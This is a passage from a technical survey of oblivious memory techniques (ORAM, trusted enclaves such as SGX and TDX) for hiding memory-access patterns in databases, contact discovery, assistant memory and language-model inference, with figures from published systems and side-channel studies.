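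With all these protections, *Oblix* retrieved the top ten values for a key in 12.7 milliseconds from a database of about 16 million records. It took 20.1 milliseconds to find the ten highest-ranked results for a keyword in the Enron collection of about 528,000 emails.

### When the data outgrow the enclave

The first version of SGX gave enclaves 128 megabytes of protected memory, of which programs could use about 95. A larger table had to stay encrypted outside this memory, and the enclave swapped pages in and out. Tinoco and colleagues found that swapping a 4-kilobyte page took 46 to 72 times as long as moving the same amount of data within the enclave, depending on the method and on whether the page came from disk. They concluded that earlier designers had mistakenly focused on minimizing computation, when swaps took most of the time.

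EnigMap reduces page swaps by packing small subtrees of buckets into pages. Oblix stored the tree level by level, which scatters a path over many pages. If a page holds 15 buckets, it can hold a subtree four levels deep, so a path through 28 levels needs 7 pages. Level-by-level storage would need 25 pages for the same path, one for the top four levels and one for each of the other 24. EnigMap also uses a faster oblivious eviction method than Oblix.

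Tinoco and colleagues compared EnigMap with the linear scan that Signal then used to match phone numbers. The scan can serve a whole batch of requests in one pass over the table, so its disadvantage shrinks as batches grow:

| Requests in a batch | EnigMap's speedup with 2^28 entries | Table size at which EnigMap overtakes the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 times | 2^14 entries (about 16,000) |
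| 100 | 150 times | 2^22 entries (about 4 million) |
| 1,000 | 15 times | 2^25 entries (about 34 million) |

The last column is more useful for language models. A vocabulary has about 2^17 entries, so on these figures a tree would be faster than a scan for single lookups but slower when a program could process a hundred lookups together. The exact thresholds are specific to Signal's code and the first version of SGX.

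Tinoco and colleagues inferred that EnigMap is 53 times faster than Oblix with 2^28 entries, because they could not compile Oblix's code. They multiplied EnigMap's speedup over Signal's scan by the slowdown that the Oblix paper had reported against the same scan.

Snoopy, a 2021 system, addresses throughput. Tinoco and colleagues describe it as running many oblivious stores in parallel, each of which can use Oblix. They expect that EnigMap could replace Oblix and make Snoopy considerably faster.

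Intel's server processors from 2021 onwards allow up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per socket, which removes most page swaps for tables of moderate size. Marathe (2024), in *Oblivious RAM in Scalable SGX*, rebuilt ZeroTrace on this hardware and reports that it ran 75.86% faster overall than the original, and 84.26% faster in the best case. Marathe also rewrote the oblivious functions in assembly, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the larger memory. Intel achieved the extra capacity partly by weakening SGX's security. The newer SGX no longer checks the integrity of memory, and it encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Marathe's design counters the repeated ciphertexts by mixing in fresh random values.

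Double obliviousness is still needed with larger memory. A confidential virtual machine with terabytes of memory can hold the tree, the position map and the stash in the same private memory, but a host using TDXRay's methods could observe accesses to all three.

### Hiding page faults in hardware

Hardware could take over part of this work. Autarky, a proposed change to SGX, hides an enclave's page faults from the host and lets the enclave manage its own paging, so the host would no longer learn which resident pages the program uses. The program could then keep its position map, its stash and a cache of recently used pages in protected memory and read them without scans. It would need ORAM only to fetch a page from outside protected memory.

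The savings depend on how often the program finds what it needs in the cache. Reading a cached page takes one ordinary memory access, while Path ORAM would move a whole path. But the host would still see each fetch from outside the cache, and a run of requests with few fetches would suggest that the program was reusing the same pages. Oblix prevents this leak with dummy fetches.

Direct reads would also be safe only if the host could not observe memory accesses more finely than by page. If the host could observe cache lines, the program would have to go back to scanning its tables. Autarky's approach resembles the reserved pages that Hornetz and colleagues suggested for TDX, and both require the chipmaker to change the processor.

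### Contact discovery at Signal

The messaging app Signal has used ORAM in enclaves to match its users' phone contacts since 2022. The first enclave-based version of this service, introduced in Signal's *Technology preview* in 2017, hid each lookup by scanning the whole list of registered numbers.

The scans became expensive as the number of users grew. A Signal engineer, gconnell (2022), in *Technology Deep Dive*, explains the replacement with an example of a billion numbers. An unprotected binary search takes about 30 steps, and a linear scan takes a billion reads. If the program runs the binary search on top of Path ORAM, each of the 30 steps reads a path of 30 blocks and writes it back, which gives

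30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 memory accesses,

or one for every 555,555 that the scan needs. The example leaves out the work of deciding where blocks go, as gconnell acknowledges, and it also leaves out lookups in the position map. The real gain is therefore smaller. It was still large enough to change the size of the service: a slide presentation by Tinoco and colleagues gives 500 servers for the 2017 design and 6 for the one of 2022.

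Signal's account also describes an attack that resembles the mapping stage of TDXRay. The host looks up a number itself, records the accesses, and waits for the same pattern in other people's requests. Path ORAM defeats this by moving an item each time it is looked up.

According to Tinoco and colleagues, the deployed program uses a hash table on top of Path ORAM. Some numbers collide in the table and take several attempts to find. The program hides this by making every lookup use as many attempts as the hardest-to-find entry in the current table needs. That maximum depends on the table's contents, so the padding protects the users' queries but reveals a little about the database. Hiding the database as well would require padding to a limit that holds for practically every possible table, which Tinoco and colleagues estimate could make the service ten to a hundred times slower. A language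 model's vocabulary is usually public, so protecting only the queries would be enough there.

### Memory for AI assistants

AI assistants that remember their users have the same problem on a larger scale. An assistant may store years of emails, messages and meeting notes, too much to keep in enclave memory for every user. If it keeps them encrypted on an ordinary disk, the host can still see which ones it fetches to answer a question. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reveal nearly as much as the question itself, because the fetched items resemble the question in meaning.

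Opal stores the memories on disk in two ORAMs, one for the text and one for embedding vectors, which represent the meaning of each piece of text. For every question it fetches 200 vectors and then the 10 best pieces of text. These numbers are fixed because varying them would leak information. Opal therefore can't follow links from one memory to the next for as long as they look useful, which is the usual way to make such searches accurate.

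Opal does the variable part of the search inside the enclave, where it keeps a small graph of people, projects, dates and document types, but not the documents' contents. If a user asks what Alice said about the budget last Monday, a language model extracts the name and date, and Opal uses the graph to narrow the candidates before fetching anything from disk. This made retrieval 13 percentage points more accurate than searching by meaning alone.

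Memory systems must also delete old items and repair their indexes, and doing so at irregular times would show the host when something had changed. Opal does this maintenance only on blocks that ordinary requests have already brought into the enclave. Over a simulated three years, Opal's accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for a conventional system that repairs its index immediately.

Kaviani and colleagues ran Opal in TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, on a year of synthetic data:

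| | Opal | Same search without protection | Whole database loaded into the enclave each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 2.32 s | 1.48 s | 6.78 s |
| Time to store a new memory | 0.94 s | About 0.48 s | 8.51 s |

Language-model calls took 1.15 seconds of Opal's answer time, so the time spent on ORAM is easier to tolerate than it would be in a tokenizer. Kaviani and colleagues estimate that infrastructure for a million users would cost $1.40 million a year, compared with $21.13 million for loading the whole database each time. A major AI provider is considering the design for a service with millions of users.

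Opal protects only what leaves the enclave. Its threat model excludes side channels inside the enclave, so it is not doubly oblivious. Kaviani and colleagues argue that TDX makes side-channel attacks much harder, and that the remaining attacks require more than ordinary observation by the host's software. The TDXRay experiments undercut that argument for page accesses, because Hornetz and colleagues observed them through the ordinary management interface. A host could use the same method to watch the program search its graph and might learn which person or project a question was about, although nobody has demonstrated this on Opal.

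Some of the missing protection would probably add little delay. Opal's largest test had about 524,000 entries, whose position map would take roughly 2 megabytes at four bytes each. Scanning the whole map for each of the 210 fetches would read about 440 megabytes, which would take a server processor a small fraction of a second. The graph is harder to protect because the search is useful only if it can follow different links for different questions. An oblivious version would have to examine the whole graph or pad every search to the length of the longest one, and Kaviani and colleagues did not measure the overhead of either.

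## Machine-learning kernels with fixed memory accesses

ORAM can hide the memory accesses of almost any program, but a program that makes the same accesses for every input does not need it. Much of machine learning can be written this way because its kernels (the routines for single steps, such as multiplying two matrices) mostly do the same arithmetic whatever the data. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) presents data-oblivious versions of five methods for SGX enclaves: support vector machines, matrix factorization, neural networks, decision trees and k-means clustering. The researchers wanted to let several organizations train a model on their combined data without revealing it to one another or to the cloud operator.

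### Decision trees and clustering

At each level, a decision tree compares one feature of the input, such as a patient's temperature, with a threshold to choose the next branch. An ordinary program follows only that branch, so its memory reads reveal which features it used and the path it took, and therefore the prediction.

An oblivious lookup needs a tree in which every path has the same public length, with dummy questions where a branch would otherwise end early. The program stores each level of the tree as an array and keeps a secret position *p*, which starts at 0. It then works as follows:

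1. It scans the whole level and uses masks to keep the feature number and threshold at position *p*.
2. It scans the whole input record in the same way to get the value of that feature.
3. It compares the value with the threshold, which gives a secret bit *b*, and sets *p* to 2*p* + *b*.
4. It repeats these steps for each level, then scans all the predictions at the bottom and keeps the one at position *p*.

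Suppose the tree tests whether a patient's temperature is above 38°C and then tests age against a different threshold in each branch. For a patient at 39°C, *b* is 1 and *p* becomes 1. The program reads both age tests and keeps the second. If that test is false, *p* becomes 2, which selects the third of the four predictions. The program makes the same reads for a patient with a normal temperature.

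The extra work grows quickly with depth. In a tree of depth 6, the oblivious program reads all 63 questions instead of 6, and in a tree of depth 10, it reads all 1,023 instead of 10. Shallow trees are common in XGBoost, a widely used program that adds the predictions of many small trees. A later system, Secure XGBoost, trains and predicts with such trees obliviously inside enclaves.

Protecting k-means adds much less overhead. The algorithm divides data points among *k* groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre, then moving each centre to the average of its points. An ordinary program already computes the distance from each point to all *k* centres, but it reveals the point's group through the memory address it uses when adding the point to the nearest centre's running total.

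The oblivious version of *k*-means finds the nearest centre with conditional moves and then updates all *k* totals, adding the point to one and zero to the others. This takes *k* additions per coordinate instead of one, but the program already computes *k* distances, so the arithmetic only roughly doubles. The program must also run for a fixed number of rounds, because stopping when the groups settle would reveal something about the data.

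Ohrimenko and colleagues report overheads several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier cryptographic methods for computing on pooled data, but those methods are very slow. Based on the counts above, the slowdown relative to an unprotected program seems to depend mainly on how much of the data the ordinary algorithm already reads.

### Branches in image classifiers

Neural networks read nearly all of their data whatever the input, because most of their work is matrix multiplication. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless reports a serious leak in the small steps between the multiplications. One of these steps is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The Torch library implemented it with a branch that wrote to memory only when a number needed replacing, so the access trace showed which neurons were active.

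Grover and colleagues collected traces for 10,000 images whose classes they knew and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier then identified the classes of other images from their traces alone, with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs. The networks achieved 99% and 79%, so the trace revealed almost as much as the encrypted prediction. Grover and colleagues assumed that the attacker saw the complete trace, which they describe as the worst case.

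Torch has 18 activation functions, including ReLU, and 15 of them contained such branches. So did max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. In all of these branches, the program either assigned a value or did nothing, so Grover and colleagues could build a tool, Privado, that finds them and replaces them with conditional moves. The average overhead was 17.18% on 11 image-recognition networks. Privado covers only the use of a trained network, not the training.

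### A transformer, step by step

Engineers often treat transformers as oblivious already. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, examined this claim for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that it holds for most of the layers. The table applies the same test to each step, treating the number of tokens as public:

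| Step | What the program reads | Are the accesses fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | One row for each token | No |
| Normalization | Every number in each vector | Yes |
| Matrix products | Every weight and every input | Yes, if the program skips nothing |
| Attention | Stored results for all earlier positions | Yes, if the program skips nothing |
| Softmax | Every score | Yes, if it finds the largest score without branching |
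| Activation function | Every number | Only without branches or lookup tables |
| Choice of the next token | The score of every token | Only with branch-free code |

To multiply a matrix *W* by a vector *x*, the program computes each number of the result as

*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ.

Matrix multiplication goes through the rows and columns in an order that depends only on their number. The private values in the input *x* change the sums but not the memory addresses accessed. Normalization, which rescales a vector using its average and spread, also reads every number in a fixed order.

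In attention, the program compares the current token with every earlier position and obtains a score *s*ᵢ for each. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ − *m*) / (e^(*s*₁ − *m*) + … + e^(*s*ₙ − *m*)),

where *m* is the largest score. The program then averages the stored vectors using these weights. It reads a position whose weight is almost zero just as it reads an important one. The number of positions grows as the text gets longer, which reveals the length, and Umar and colleagues do not try to hide that.

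Activation functions need more care. Modern libraries usually compute ReLU without branching, using a vector instruction that takes the larger of zero and the input. GELU, a smoother function used in GPT-2, follows one formula for all inputs. But if a programmer speeds it up with a table of precomputed results, the addresses read from the table will depend on private values. Whether a transformer program is oblivious therefore depends on its implementation as well as its mathematical description. Even with fixed addresses, arithmetic whose running time varies with its inputs can leak information.

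### Choosing the next token

The simplest way to choose the next token is argmax, which takes the one with the highest score. An ordinary loop branches whenever it finds a new highest score, so the last such branch reveals which token was chosen. The oblivious version scans all the scores and uses conditional moves to update the highest score and its token number. Umar and colleagues ran a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in SGX and found that this added less than 0.4% to total generation time. The share is probably smaller in larger models, because the rest of the computation grows much faster than the vocabulary.

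Most chat services draw the token at random instead, with probabilities given by softmax. A program usually does this by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and adding up probabilities until the total exceeds it. Stopping there would reveal the token, so an oblivious program continues to the end and counts the running totals that are at or below the random number. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the random number is 0.6, one total is below it, so the program skips one token and chooses the second.

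Top-k sampling first discards all but the *k* most likely tokens. Programs often find these tokens with a partial sort whose memory accesses depend on the scores. A bitonic sort would avoid this dependence, but for Llama 3.2's vocabulary it would take about 10 million operations, as many as the reshuffle in square-root ORAM.

Searching for a cutoff takes less work. The program starts with a score in the middle of the possible range, counts how many tokens score higher, and uses the count to move the cutoff up or down. If the scores are 16-bit numbers, 16 rounds are enough to find the *k*th-highest score. Each round reads every score in the same order, and the cutoff stays in a register. The 16 rounds make about 2.1 million comparisons in total. The program then uses masks to set the probabilities of lower-scoring tokens to zero. Ties may leave slightly more than *k* tokens. For top-p sampling,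 which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, the program can use the same search but add up probabilities instead of counting tokens.

A processor can make dozens of these comparisons with one vector instruction, so the search should take well under a millisecond. That is far less than the 37 milliseconds or so that GPT-2 took per token in Umar and colleagues' unprotected test.

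### Paged key-value caches

During decode, a model reuses the attention keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. Many servers keep them in a paged key-value cache, which divides memory into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and uses a table to record which blocks belong to which conversation. A 50-token prompt then takes four blocks regardless of its wording. The server chooses free blocks according to when conversations begin, grow and end, so the basic design is oblivious if those times and the conversation lengths are public.

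Sharing blocks between prompts can reveal that two prompts begin with the same text. When they do, the server can reuse the stored blocks from the earlier prompt instead of recomputing them. The host may then see that fewer blocks were written and can infer the match. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *SparSEEty* that other researchers have used timing differences from key-value caches to recover prompts. An operator can avoid revealing matches between users' texts by sharing only blocks that hold public text, such as the service's standing instructions.

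Some servers also save memory by discarding cached tokens that seem unimportant, or by reading only those most relevant to the current token. The attention step then reads different positions for different texts, so its accesses are no longer fixed.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Operators can make a similar saving in the feed-forward step, which has between 11,008 and 24,576 neurons per layer in the models that Jo and colleagues studied. Each neuron multiplies its activation by its own row of weights, and the model adds up the results. A program can skip the weights of any neuron whose activation is zero, because they contribute nothing. In models with ReLU or a variant of it, the average neuron was active for only 1.5% to 26% of tokens, depending on the model.

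This shortcut makes the weight accesses depend on the text. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the resulting leak in an Intel TDX virtual machine running PowerInfer, a program that uses the shortcut to run models faster on CPUs. Each neuron's weights took up 6 or 8 kilobytes, more than a memory page, so page faults were enough to reveal which neurons were active.

They assumed that the host had a copy of the public model and could calculate which neurons any candidate token would activate. They reconstructed the text one token at a time, using the model to rank the possible next tokens by likelihood and choosing the first whose activation pattern matched the observations. Fifteen yes-or-no signals could in principle distinguish all 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabulary, if they divided the tokens evenly. In practice, 100 well-chosen neurons in the first layer were enough for all five models.

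With these 100 neurons, both prompts and replies were recovered with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Observing up to 100 neurons slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, compared with 33% to 114% for the whole first layer. With fewer neurons, errors could be hard to spot because the model produced plausible guesses. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" was recovered as "19 April 2001".

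The attack still worked on models whose fine-tuning was hidden from the host. With 200 neurons, four of the five models leaked text with a BLEU score of at least 0.98, and the fifth reached 0.91 with 400 neurons. Moving the most active half of the neurons to a GPU protected some models more than others. The score for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, fell to 0.03, but three other models still leaked everything through just 50 of the neurons left on the CPU.

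These results apply only to servers that skip inactive neurons, and two of the five models normally have few of them. For those two, Jo and colleagues used an existing method to set the smallest half of the activations to zero. Still, the experiment assumed that the embedding lookup was already protected, so an operator who secures the lookup tables and then turns on neuron skipping could expose the text again. The results also suggest that a branching ReLU is more dangerous in a language model than in an image classifier, because it too reveals which neurons are active.

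Turning off the shortcut removes the leak but also loses the speedup, which Jo and colleagues put at up to twofold. They also consider fetching the weights through ORAM and shuffling the neurons' positions once, though the shuffle would not stop a host that can submit its own prompts.

By a rough count, using ORAM to fetch only the active neurons would move more data than reading the whole layer. OPT-6.7b has 16,384 neurons per layer and the fewest active ones, about 242 for an average token. In a Path ORAM with four blocks per bucket, fetching one neuron means reading and writing 120 blocks, or about 29,000 for all 242. Reading the whole layer takes only 16,384. ORAM would also have to access the position map and make dummy fetches to hide how many neurons were active.

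### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models use a similar shortcut by design. In each layer, a small component called the router chooses a few feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token. If a layer uses 8 of 128 experts per token, there are about 1.4 trillion possible selections, far more than the number of tokens in a vocabulary.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a transformer on 100 million tokens of text and the corresponding expert selections. Given only the selections for new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler network recovered 63.1%. Adding noise to the selections reduced accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

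That experiment took the expert selections as given, so it does not show how easily a host could observe them. If the experts are in CPU memory, page faults should reveal the selections, because an expert's weights typically span many pages. If the experts are on several machines, the host can see which machines exchange encrypted messages. If a GPU enclave holds the whole model, the selections would stay hidden under the usual assumption about GPU memory.

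Even the total number of tokens each expert receives may leak information. *MoEcho* (2025), one of the first studies of this leak in prompts, describes an attack that uses only the number of prompt tokens each expert receives during prefill. The attack uses a classifier to predict which of 116 common illnesses a health question mentions. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) extends the concern to training data, arguing that fine-tuning leaves a recognizable pattern in how a model uses its experts.

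One remedy is to run every expert on every token and use masks to discard the unwanted results. Another is to give every expert the same number of tokens, adding dummies where necessary. The table counts how many times an expert processes a token in a layer with 128 experts, 8 of which the router selects for each token:

| Method | One token during decode | A 1,024-token prompt | Increase for the prompt |
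|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routing | 8 | 8,192 | None |
| Every expert for every token | 128 | 131,072 | 16 times |
| Padding to the largest possible load | 128 | 131,072 | 16 times |
| Padding to twice the average load | 128 | 16,384 | 2 times |

Padding to the largest possible load saves no computation, because the router might send all 1,024 tokens to the same expert. Padding to twice the average takes much less computation for a long prompt, but some experts may receive more tokens than they can hold. The server would then have to drop tokens, which changes the answer, or do extra work, which reveals the overflow. If the router assigned tokens at random, the average load would be 64 and a load above 128 would be extremely unlikely. Real prompts spread tokens less evenly, and one that repeated the same word many times could overload a few experts.

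The server must also hide which expert's list each token joins, for example with an oblivious sort, and the table leaves out that work. However, experts account for only part of the running time. If they take 70% of it, a 16-fold increase in their work makes the whole model take about 11.5 times as long (0.3 + 0.7 × 16), and a twofold increase makes it take 1.7 times as long.

Serving many users at once may reduce the slowdown from running every expert during decode, when much of the time is spent reading weights. With 64 tokens in a batch and random routing, the server would already read the weights of about 98% of the experts, so running all of them would add arithmetic but very few weight reads.

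### Sparse training

Training can use shortcuts of this kind too. TENNOR, the enclave training system by Qu and colleagues, is designed to keep such a shortcut while hiding its memory accesses. It targets classifiers whose output layer may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, one for each possible label. An earlier system, SLIDE, trains such a layer quickly by updating only the neurons likely to respond strongly to each input. It finds them with a hash table that tends to put similar items in the same bucket, so the buckets it opens depend on the private data.

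TENNOR reverses the search by finding the requests that match each bucket of neurons. Each input in a batch requests a fixed number of buckets, and the program arranges all the requests in an oblivious hash table. It then reads every bucket in order, once for the whole batch, and uses masks to copy the contents to the matching requests. All buckets are padded to the same size. After computing the updates, the program merges duplicates and writes the neurons back the same way.

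Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with SLIDE running on Path ORAM, both inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. With batches of 32 inputs, TENNOR was between 13 and 470 times faster, depending on the dataset and the number of processor threads. These are the results with 44 threads:

| Output neurons | Path ORAM, one batch | TENNOR, one batch | TENNOR, one pass over the dataset (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
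| About 31,000 | 2.6 hours | 248 seconds | 30.5 hours |
| About 93,000 | 16 hours | 696 seconds | 257 hours |
| About 325,000 | 208 hours | 1,578 seconds | 24,364 hours |

The baseline ran on a single thread, which accounts for some of the difference. It also used 50 hash tables, while TENNOR used one. However, the baseline had an easier task because it was not doubly oblivious. Even with the improvement, one pass over the largest dataset would take about 2.8 years.

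An ordinary dense layer, which updates every neuron, would be a more informative comparison because its accesses are already fixed. The largest network has 128 neurons in its hidden layer, so computing all 325,056 outputs for a batch takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, and training takes roughly three times as many. Qu and colleagues' figures suggest that hiding the positions of non-zero inputs, which TENNOR leaves public, would add at most the 0.07% mentioned earlier. For the largest dataset, that is about 1.1 seconds for 6.6 billion multiplications. At the same rate, the dense output layer would need less than a second of arithmetic per batch, compared with TENNOR's 26 minutes.

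This estimate leaves out some work, such as updating the stored weights, but the gap is so large that the dense layer would very probably still be faster. TENNOR's advantage over Path ORAM therefore does not show that the sparse shortcut is still worthwhile once its accesses are hidden. Qu and colleagues tested TENNOR only on these wide classifiers, so their results do not show how it would perform on a transformer.

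## Hiding which token embedding is fetched

The embedding table has one row for each token, so the address of the row a program reads identifies the token. If each row takes 8,192 bytes, as in the earlier example, and the table starts at address *A*, the row for token *x* starts at *A* + 8,192*x*. A host that knows where the table's pages are can therefore calculate *x* from the address. Umar and colleagues confirmed that such lookups leak inside an SGX enclave, though only with a small table of 256 rows whose physical address they already knew.

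The lookup is a shortcut for a matrix product. Let *W* be the table, with *n* rows of *d* values, and let *b* be a list of *n* numbers with a 1 at position *x* and 0 everywhere else. Then

embedding of token *x* = *b*₁*W*₁ + *b*₂*W*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*W*ₙ = *W*ₓ,

where *W*ᵢ is row *i*. The full sum reads every row and so hides *x*. An ordinary program skips the terms that are zero, which reveals *x*, just as skipping inactive neurons reveals which ones are active. A program can avoid the leak by reading every row, by moving the rows around with ORAM, or by calculating the vector without a table.

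### Scanning the table

A linear scan reads all *n* rows and uses masks to keep one. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so with 4,096 two-byte values per row, a scan reads

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

for every token. At 200 gigabytes per second, roughly the peak memory speed of the server that Umar and colleagues used, this takes about 5 milliseconds. In the earlier example of a 300-token reply with 20 milliseconds between tokens, the scans would lengthen the reply from 6.5 seconds to about 8.

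A 256-token prompt would need 1.3 seconds of scanning if the program made a separate pass for each token. But the program has all the prompt's tokens before it starts, so it can serve them in one pass:

```
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    read row i
    for each token j in the batch:
        mask = all ones if i equals the number of token j, otherwise all zeros
        result[j] = result[j] OR (row i AND mask)
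```

The program now reads the table from memory once, in about 5 milliseconds, however many tokens the batch contains. The order of its accesses depends only on the size of the table and the number of tokens. During decode, each conversation has only one new token at a time, so the server can share each read of the table only among the conversations it is handling then.

Sharing the pass doesn't reduce the masking work, which grows with the number of tokens and would eventually take longer than reading the table. A processor with fast matrix-multiplication hardware could compute the full matrix product instead. That takes about 525 million multiplications per token, or about 7% of what a model with eight billion parameters already does.

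### Storing the table in ORAM

ORAM moves far less data for a single lookup. With four blocks per bucket, Circuit ORAM reads and writes 216 blocks per request, or about 3.5 megabytes for rows of this size. The table compares this with scanning and leaves out the position maps, which add little when the rows are so long:

| Tokens looked up together | Separate scans | One shared scan | Circuit ORAM |
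|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 GB | 1.05 GB | 3.5 MB |
| 16 | 16.8 GB | 1.05 GB | 57 MB |
| 256 | 269 GB | 1.05 GB | 906 MB |

At about 300 tokens, a shared scan moves no more data than Circuit ORAM. The scan can also run on many cores in parallel, whereas ORAM requests must run one after another because each one changes the tree, the stash and the position map.

ORAM can serve several lookups together if the program knows its future requests early enough. *LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) uses this to protect embedding tables during training, when the program can read the next batches of training data in advance. In this design, the table sits in CPU memory as a Path ORAM tree, and a trusted GPU holds the position map and stash.

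A preprocessing program groups the rows that training will soon need together and draws one random leaf for each group. When the GPU uses a row, it assigns the row to the leaf of the next group that contains it. The rows in a group therefore tend to lie on the same path when the GPU needs them, so a single path read can fetch them all, and the host still sees paths to random leaves.

Large groups are harder to fit back into the tree, so more rows stay in the stash. Rajat and colleagues made the buckets near the root up to twice as large as those at the leaves, which reduced the overflow. For the embedding table of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, with 262,144 rows of 4 kilobytes each, their best design was 5.4 times faster than Path ORAM.

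The design also makes dummy reads whenever the stash gets too full, and their number depends on the data. With groups of eight and the larger buckets, it made 0.35 dummy reads per access when no row repeated until every row had been used, but 0.009 on the language data. A host that could count the dummy reads might learn how repetitive the training data was.

LAORAM does not work for answering prompts. The server knows the whole prompt before it looks up the first token, but it assigned each row's current leaf when it last used that row, before the prompt arrived, so it could not use the prompt to put the rows on the same path.

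### Calculating the vector instead

Deep hash embedding removes the table. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation*, designed it to save memory in systems that recommend films or products, where a table may need a row for each of a billion videos. Umar and colleagues noticed that it also hides the lookup. For a token number *x*, the program works as follows:

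1. It computes *k* hashes of *x*, each with its own fixed constants *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ:
   *h*ᵢ = ((*a*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ) mod *p*ᵢ) mod *m*,
   where "mod" means the remainder after division, *p*ᵢ is a prime number larger than *m*, and *m* is one million.
2. It scales each hash to a number between −1 and 1: *u*ᵢ = 2*h*ᵢ/(*m* − 1) − 1.
3. It feeds the list *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ through a small neural network, whose output is the embedding vector.

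A small example uses two hashes, with *m* = 10 and both primes equal to 13. The first hash has *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, and the second has *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Token 6 gives 27 and 31, whose remainders after division by 13 are 1 and 5, so its list is (−0.78, 0.11). Token 7 gives 31 and 36, whose remainders are 5 and 10. Dividing the 10 by *m* leaves a remainder of 0, so the list is (0.11, −1).

The hashes give neighbouring token numbers unrelated lists. This helps because token numbers are arbitrary, yet a network given the numbers themselves would initially treat tokens 6 and 7 as similar. Using many hashes also ensures that no two tokens share a whole list, even if they share a few entries. Kang and colleagues used 1,024 hashes and found that accuracy fell sharply with fewer than eight.

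Only the arithmetic depends on *x*. The program reads the same constants and weights in the same order for every token, so its memory accesses are fixed as long as the network's activation function does not branch. Making the program constant-time takes more care, because computing a remainder usually involves a division, whose running time can depend on its operands. Multiplications and shifts can replace the division. Umar and colleagues leave side channels in floating-point arithmetic to other defences.

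The methods compare as follows for one lookup, where the network's layers grow in proportion to *k*:

| Method | Work per lookup | Memory | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | O(*n*) | O(*n*) | None |
| Tree-based ORAM | O(log² *n*) | O(*n*) | None |
| Deep hash embedding | O(*k*²) | O(*k*²) | Needs training |

The computation needed for deep hash embedding does not depend directly on vocabulary size, although a larger vocabulary may need a larger network. The method is hard to justify without a security requirement because it is slow. Kang and colleagues measured 76.1 seconds for a million lookups on a CPU, compared with 3.4 seconds for an ordinary table.

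### Results for GPT-2

Umar and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 medium, the 355-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, in an SGX enclave with 16 threads. Its table has 50,257 rows of 1,024 four-byte values. The prompt had 256 tokens and the reply had 128. The times below are for one conversation at a time, and the last column combines their two measurements using the formula for total time given earlier:

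| Method | Prefill (ms) | Each later token (ms) | Whole reply (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected lookup | 183.7 | 37.2 | 4.91 |
| Linear scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 7.79 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 9.90 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 5.15 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 | 5.13 |

Deep hash embedding is clearly faster in prefill, where it processes all 256 tokens in one matrix product and adds only 6 milliseconds. Over the whole reply, though, it saves 0.02 seconds compared with Circuit ORAM.

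Deep hash embedding's advantage over Circuit ORAM grows when the server handles several conversations at once. With 12 conversations, a token took 118.9 milliseconds with deep hash embedding and 126.9 with Circuit ORAM, compared with 117.6 without protection. Deep hash embedding lengthened a whole reply by 2% to 5%, depending on the number of conversations, while Circuit ORAM lengthened it by up to 12%.

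Path ORAM is so slow here because of its stash. Umar and colleagues adapted ZeroTrace's code and gave Path ORAM 150 stash slots and Circuit ORAM 10. If the code still checks every stash slot for every place on the path, one Path ORAM lookup takes about 20,000 conditional moves of 4-kilobyte rows.

The scan could probably have been much faster. The program read the table separately for each token, 256 times for the prompt, but this added only 1.4 milliseconds per token in prefill, compared with 20 in decode. This is probably because each lookup ran on a single thread, so the other 15 were idle when there was only one token to look up. The decode times support this explanation, since scanning for 12 conversations added 22 milliseconds, only slightly more than scanning for one. If the program had split each scan across all the threads at the speed it reached in prefill, decode would have taken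 about 38.6 milliseconds per token, the same as with Circuit ORAM.

### What replacing the table does to the model

A scan and an ORAM return exactly the vectors the model learned, but deep hash embedding returns new ones that the model has to learn to use. Umar and colleagues replaced the table in the trained model, then continued training on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They found they had to train the entire model, not only the new network.

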